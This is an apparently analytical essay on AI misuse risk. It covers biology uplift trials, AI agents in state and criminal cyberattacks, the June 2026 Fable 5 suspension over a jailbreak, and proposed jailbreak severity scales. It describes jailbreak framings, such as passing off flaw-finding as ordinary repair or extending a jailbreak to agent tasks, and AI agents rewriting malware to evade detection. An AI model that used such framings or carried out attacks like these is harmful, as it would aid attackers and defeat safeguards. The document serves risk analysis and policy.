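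In September 2026, Anthropic described a defensive exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5.1 to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The teams with experts scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Nobody could check this because no team worked without it.

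If this result holds for harmful work, AI may already let trained biologists do without some specialist knowledge. That would help people of intermediate skill, such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, more than complete beginners. The plant disease experts still noticed trade-offs the model had missed. Anthropic's testers also found that people who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

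### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no benefit from AI. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, perhaps because the tasks were fairly basic. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. In up to 39 four-hour sessions, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants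 received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

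The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had chosen the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So the null result doesn't rule out a gain that a security agency would care about.

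The trial does count against a very large gain. The interval runs from roughly 10 percentage points below the control group to 7 above it, well below the increase of more than 20 that the team had planned for. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed in his main AI scenario that an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates would become able to make a virus. An increase of that size now looks unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work, though people with a year might gain more.

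Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and they finished about six days sooner on average. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that a small gain is a better guess than none, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

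The five people who succeeded with only the internet show that about 1 in 15 novices could do the core work without AI, given a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to find or build that laboratory, obtain the materials and join the separate tasks into one project, none of which the trial tested.

One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher also warned that the trial may underestimate how much a model can help someone practised at using it. For example, two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

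### Bad advice or lack of practical skill

Novices do far better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Ninety percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

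The large advantage on the computer nearly vanished in the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, better advice will help only a little, and this barrier should last through several more generations of models. Alternatively, the advice may have been wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, searched participants' chats and notebooks from the laboratory trial for evidence of bad advice. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right fragments before they could assemble anything. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered the right fragments along with several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

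This makes the manual work look easier, because the success rate becomes 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people had started with the right fragments and method and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful at the bench.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions much better. The null result therefore offers little reassurance about current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a weak defence.

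Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, so that researchers can check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

Even a large gain in a future trial wouldn't raise the risk by the same factor, because an attacker also needs a motive and materials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

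### Biologists with unclear aims

Outside trials, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 gives the most detailed public account of worrying biological use. It includes the 30-day search that found about 35 mostly civilian research efforts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biology, and notes that Anthropic blocked this activity although no law required it to.

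Unlike the people in the laboratory trial, these users are working scientists, who may already have the equipment and practical skill that novices lack. The trials of trained biologists are therefore a better guide to what they could gain. Their intentions are much harder to judge, because a vaccine researcher may ask the same questions as someone designing a weapon.

The cases therefore show that capable people seek help with dangerous biology, but not that anyone came closer to a weapon. Multiplying 35 by twelve to estimate a year's total would be a mistake, because a year-long research project would turn up in every monthly search.

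### Faster and larger cyberattacks

In cybersecurity the gains are easier to see. As recently as October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google had reached a similar conclusion that January. By November, it had found malware that queried a language model while running.

The same month, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

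By September 2026, Anthropic found that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group, whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a tool, because the attacker has to build another, but they gain much less time if AI agents do the rebuilding.

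Anthropic also described criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

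Anthropic concludes from cases like these that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and argues that even a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. The Russian case is poor evidence for this because state espionage groups were sophisticated before they had AI. ShinyHunters was also already carrying out large thefts. Both cases show capable attackers becoming faster and reaching more victims. A politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to sustain a campaign against several victims is better evidence. So is one of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals, who left a server's address and several passwords exposed. Someone that careless might not have managed such an operation without AI.

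Anthropic tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth AI added to each operation, but nobody carried out the same attacks without AI for comparison. The cases also don't show how much another model would have helped. If the attackers could easily have switched to a competitor, they may have gained little from Claude in particular, even if AI in general helped them a great deal.

### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

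Records of software flaws offer a partial check on these accounts, because specialists track both the flaws people discover and the ones attackers use. The technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the number of flaws recorded that year had already passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

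Attackers did not exploit more than 98% of the recorded flaws. This fits Herley's argument that criminals ignore opportunities that don't pay, and it is a reason not to assume that attackers will exploit every flaw an AI system finds.

However, a constant share means that the number of exploited flaws appears to have grown as fast as the number discovered. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers exploited, compared with at most about 700 for 2025. If the extra flaws had all been obscure ones that only defenders would look for, the number exploited would have stayed about the same and the share would have halved.

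The figures include only the exploitation that investigators detected, and attackers may yet use flaws that became public late in the year. A flaw that criminals used against one company also counts the same as a flaw they used against ten thousand. The count doesn't record whether the attackers had help from AI, so we can't tell from it how much of the growth AI caused.

### What can be learned from a record without a catastrophe

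Published cases of misuse overrepresent careless attackers, because a company can report only what it detects and is more likely to detect careless people. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 20 careful ones use a model, and the company catches half of the careless ones but only one of the careful ones. Careful attackers would then make up 17% of all attackers but only 2% of detected cases. They include anyone who evades bans well or is saving a jailbreak for a later model.

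Companies also choose which cases to publish, which biases the record in the opposite direction. Anthropic writes that the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Readers therefore see few ordinary scams and a high proportion of impressive operations. Since nobody outside the company knows how strong either effect is, the mix of published cases is a poor guide to who misuses the model. A rise in the number of cases could come from more attackers or from better detection. Misuse of open-weight models is mostly missing from such reports because no company monitors how those models are used.

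Despite these gaps, the record shows that AI has given cyberattackers real help, since AI agents largely carried out attacks in which victims lost data. In biology, nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack that depended on help from a chatbot.

That absence proves little. Righetti's median estimates of the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic are 0.15% without AI and 1% with it. Someone who considers the two figures equally likely to describe the world today should lower the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to 49.8% after a year without such an epidemic. Lowering it to 25% would take about 130 years without one.

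There are also several possible reasons for the quiet. The expected number of successful attacks with a model's help is roughly

attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to success

If any of these is close to zero, the result will be too. A developer might credit its safeguards, a sceptic might reply that almost nobody tried, and a biologist might think those who tried would have failed in the lab anyway. All three would expect to have seen little harm so far, but they would disagree about what happens if the developer removes its filters or releases a much better model.

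Other evidence can partly separate these explanations. Red-team tests measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, and laboratory trials measure whether the help is useful. The number of attempts is the least certain of the three. The eleven months without filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms are weak evidence of it, because would-be attackers are so rare. Developers could say more, because their classifiers and reviewers detect some failed attempts. A regular count of serious attempts, including those that safeguards blocked, would show whether many people tried and failed in a quiet year or hardly anyone tried. Anthropic's threat report gives case studies instead of such totals.

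## The Fable 5 suspension and the grading of jailbreaks

Counting serious attempts at misuse would take months, but a government that hears of a new jailbreak may have to decide within days whether to act. The US government faced that decision in June 2026 over a jailbreak of Fable 5. It disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two had no agreed scale for judging it.

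### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version of the model, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to find software flaws, despite its safeguards, by presenting the work as ordinary repair instead of a security review. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relied mostly on unnamed sources, Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday evening. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.

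Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the model went offline. An Amazon spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the calls, but told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. Anthropic later confirmed that the government's order followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June are hard to reconcile. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

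The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

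On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

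### Why the two sides disagreed

The government never published a technical case for the order. Someone familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated problem and that the company could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access.

Officials might understandably have been alarmed. If Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards within two days of release, a foreign intelligence service presumably could too, and Anthropic itself would not give the public the underlying model without those safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat to national security, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, a modest jailbreak of a very capable model is more worrying than a complete jailbreak of a weak one.

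Anthropic instead judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained with it. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so an American export order could not stop foreign attackers from using it.

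Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its main product back on sale. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, gave Anthropic some outside support. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report, according to Fortune (2026). In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she said Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department.

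In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explained that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work, since programmers need a model that can fix a flaw, explain why the fix matters and check that it works.

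More than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. But Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The others' call for withdrawal is evidence of what security professionals think of such export controls, but it is little evidence of how serious this jailbreak was.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the flaws described in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Known and planted flaws are useful for checking whether a safeguard fails, because the tester knows the right answer, but they may be far too easy to show the limits of what the model can do.

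A better test would apply the technique to software containing flaws that only Mythos 5 is known to find. If Fable 5 found 40 out of 50, Anthropic's claim that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos would be wrong. If it found none of the 50, the true success rate on similar flaws would probably be below 6%. Anthropic's account doesn't describe a test like this.

Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Even if CAISI was right about the safeguards as a whole, officials may still have been right to worry about one gap in them.

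### What the fix cost

The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company admits that the classifier blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but doing so made the model worse for defenders, much as she had predicted.

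The benefit of the fix is less clear. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests showed could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, the fix barely hinders attackers and mainly inconveniences programmers. The fix helps more if the officials were right to suspect that the jailbreak could give access to Mythos's stronger abilities, because Opus 4.8 cannot match those.

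Even before the fix, Fable 5 had a wider safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, so it blocked more requests that were probably harmless. After the model returned, Anthropic explained in a post how its cyber classifiers are meant to handle four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
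| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, installing updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

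Widening the margin can block many harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. As an invented example, suppose that programmers send a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. A wider margin cuts the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses from 2% to 0.5%, but raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to 4%. On average, the classifier then stops 1.5 more harmful requests and blocks about 30,000 more harmless ones, or about 20,000 for each extra harmful request stopped.

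This might be worthwhile if the harmful request could shut down a power grid, but not if it would reveal a flaw that any free scanner can find. Many of the people interrupted would be repairing software, so some flaws would stay open for longer.

A wider margin also creates more trivial jailbreaks. Anyone who rewords a harmless blocked request and gets an answer has technically got past a safeguard. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this category. A regulator who only counted jailbreaks could therefore rate a cautious company below one that blocked less.

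### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

In response, Anthropic began developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, level 0 is informational, and levels 1 to 4 are low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

CNAS had published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its criteria overlap considerably with Anthropic's scale, but the scale covers only cybersecurity, whereas CNAS wanted the government to use the criteria for any dangerous subject.

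| What an assessor asks | Anthropic's term | CNAS's term |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, beyond what attackers can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks does the method work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much work and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No direct equivalent |
| Does it work only for one reply, or also in long conversations and when the model acts as an agent? | No direct equivalent | Depth |
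| How easily can other people get hold of the method? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

When Anthropic grades jailbreaks, it separates skill at hacking from skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one measure and low on the other. The score for capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the jailbroken model supplies. It falls if the model lists many supposed flaws and most are false, because the attacker still needs an expert to sort them. The score for ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs.

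Anthropic has no term for what CNAS calls the depth of a jailbreak. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The extended version is much more useful to a hacker, because an agent can do the repetitive work of an attack as well as explain it.

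CNAS doesn't say how to combine its criteria. Anthropic adds the four scores together, which may look odd because the expected-harm calculations used elsewhere multiply their factors. But suppose that each point on any axis makes a jailbreak k times as dangerous. Then

danger = constant × k^(capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability)

Adding points is the same as multiplying the danger, so a score of zero multiplies the danger by 1 instead of removing it. A useless jailbreak that everybody knew about would still get a high total. Anthropic avoids this with a separate rule that assigns level 0 to any jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, regardless of its other scores.

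Adding the scores also lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability totals 6, the same as one that scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. Someone worried about determined attackers would fear the first more, because it adds more capability and a group that has already found it doesn't care how hard it is for others to find.

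Anthropic leaves room for such cases by treating the calculated level as a minimum that assessors can raise. They might do so if a jailbreak has led the model to a new critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

Amazon's technique would now score high for discoverability, because newspapers have described it. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the technique's capability gain is zero, and so is its overall level. Officials would presumably have disputed the capability score. The scale would have narrowed their disagreement with Anthropic to a question that an experiment could answer, though it would not have settled the disagreement itself.

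CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, and test it on other companies' models before judging its severity.

Outside testing would also reduce developers' power to grade jailbreaks of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't promise to act. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic committed to telling the government about significant jailbreaks and sharing its new safeguards for independent testing. This improves the government's access to evidence, but Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks were significant.

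### How Log4Shell drops to zero

Anthropic's Log4Shell example is easier to follow with numbers. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers.

Suppose that just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a skilled attacker had a 1% chance of finding it within a month using the available tools, and a 90% chance using a jailbroken model. These figures are invented, but they match Anthropic's assumption that no existing tool could find the flaw. The model raises the chance by 89 percentage points, and the flaw is in so much software that the capability gain would be severe.

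Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker's chance of finding it is close to 100% with or without the model. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak falls to level 0.

A jailbreak can also count as severe under Anthropic's draft if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money that a harmful task requires, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A jailbreak that let a model do a month of an expert's work in ten minutes could therefore score high, even if other tools could produce the same result.

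Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the base score describes only the flaw, not what else attackers could use. That suits the owner of an unpatched server, who is in as much danger as ever, but a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first is better served by a score that changes with attackers' other options.

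A jailbreak can be graded level 0 even when the danger is serious. In the days after Log4Shell became public, anyone could look up how to exploit it, and many companies had not yet repaired their systems. A jailbreak that explained the flaw would have scored close to zero while attacks were spreading rapidly. That score would have been correct, since the jailbreak added almost nothing, but a government could have learned little from it about how much trouble its hospitals and power companies were in.

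Anthropic built the same moving comparison into Fable 5's classifiers. They are supposed to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Once those models catch up, finding the same flaws becomes low-risk, and Anthropic has a reason to let Fable 5 do it. This should help defenders, who otherwise couldn't use a capability that attackers could get elsewhere. But progress at one company can also lead another to loosen its safeguards.

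In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's July draft, so the Forum may have developed its system from that draft, though the resemblance doesn't prove it. No government appears to have promised to base its decisions on either system.

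### How the baseline can hide a growing risk

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 with no AI, 2 in 1,000 with the AI tools of 2023, 9 in 1,000 with the best model now on sale, and 10 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model's developer could truthfully report three different results, depending on the baseline it chose.

| Comparison | Increase in successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
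| No AI | 9 |
| The AI tools of 2023 | 8 |
| The best rival model today | 1 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used fixed years as baselines for biological and chemical weapons, so the baselines do not include help from later AI models. Anthropic used a moving baseline in its statement about the Fable 5 order, when it said that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry.

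If every company compares its model with the others, all of them can report almost no added risk while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose two companies now offer equally good models, and an attacker with either has a 10 in 1,000 chance of success. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other one. But withdrawing both would cut the chance to 2 in 1,000, if attackers went back to the tools of 2023.

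A limit on the risk each new model may add doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 2 in 1,000 to an attacker's chance of success, and companies take turns releasing models that each add 1 in 1,000. After 20 releases, the chance has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 21 in 1,000 without anyone breaking the rule. If the regulator had compared every model with the situation before the first release, it would have blocked the third one.

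Badly protected models can have the same effect as very capable ones. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. A company with much stronger safeguards could argue that its safeguards achieve little, since an attacker can use one of those models instead. But that argument doesn't hold for an attacker who needs an ability that only the best model has.

FAR.AI responded by trying to improve the weakest safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. If every company met it, attackers would have worse alternatives, so each company's safeguards would prevent more harm. This is a good reason to regulate the industry as a whole, because one company's spending on safeguards becomes more worthwhile when its competitors also spend.

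### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the difference one company's actions make, given what everyone else is doing. Absolute risk is the overall danger, including the part that would exist without that company. In the example of the two equal models, each company's marginal risk is zero, but the absolute risk from attackers is 10 successes per 1,000 attempts.

Anthropic's risk reports rate both the industry-wide danger and the company's own contribution to it. This prevents Anthropic from making the danger look small just by pointing to its competitors. But in February it gave both the same verbal rating, so readers can't tell how much larger the industry-wide risk might be.

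The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a related distinction between what the company will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 2 had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

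OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains a similar exception. OpenAI promises that before it relaxes its requirements because of a competitor, it will confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The promise about overall risk restricts OpenAI less than it seems to. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, removing OpenAI's own might not increase the overall risk much, because attackers could already use the rival's model. The exception is tempting for the same reason. The promise to announce the change may be more useful, because it would alert governments that competition was weakening safeguards.

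Many companies also set limits based on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and identifies capability thresholds as common to them. A developer whose model reaches such a threshold has to add protections. A competitor's progress can't move a fixed threshold, though an exception like OpenAI's can still change what the developer has to do when a model reaches it.

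Marginal risk is the right measure for a company asking whether holding back alone would make the world safer. A government can act on all the companies at once, so it needs to know the absolute risk and how far a common rule would reduce it. A company's report that its model adds almost no risk may be honest and still be a poor reason not to regulate the industry.

The Fable 5 order combined the two badly. The official who spoke to Axios justified it by how capable Mythos was, which is closer to an argument about absolute risk. But the order applied to one company and left attackers free to use every other model that could find the same flaws. Restricting one company made sense if the danger came only from abilities unique to Mythos, but the government then needed evidence that the jailbreak could give access to those abilities.

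### When open models catch up

The Combating Terrorism Center points out that open-weight models raise the baseline permanently, because their developers can't recall them. Users can also try to remove these models' refusals. With the largest models, this is still unreliable and often makes the model less capable, so the fair comparison is with what the model can still do once its refusals are removed.

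Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Suppose they take eight months. If testers discover a jailbreak of the closed model in month two and Anthropic repairs it in month three, attackers get one month's use of abilities they couldn't otherwise get, compared with six months if Anthropic never repairs it. A jailbreak discovered in month nine gives attackers no new abilities and would score zero on Anthropic's scale.

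How much those months matter depends on the attack. A hacker could break into many companies in one month. Someone who needs a year of help to build a biological weapon could start up to eight months earlier, but could soon have gotten the same help from an open model. Delaying the project still helps if governments use the time to prepare.

By month nine, jailbreaking the closed model adds no marginal risk, but the absolute risk may be higher than ever, because the dangerous ability is now available to people whom no company can monitor or ban. This can no longer be reversed, yet anyone who looked only at jailbreak grades would think the problem had gone away.

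The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to assess it before release. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They compared the trained model with other open and closed models, and it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

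The comparison with o3 is informative because OpenAI had already judged o3 against a threshold that didn't depend on rivals. Comparing gpt-oss only with earlier open models would have been much less reassuring. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can say its release changes little, and nobody can take the models back.
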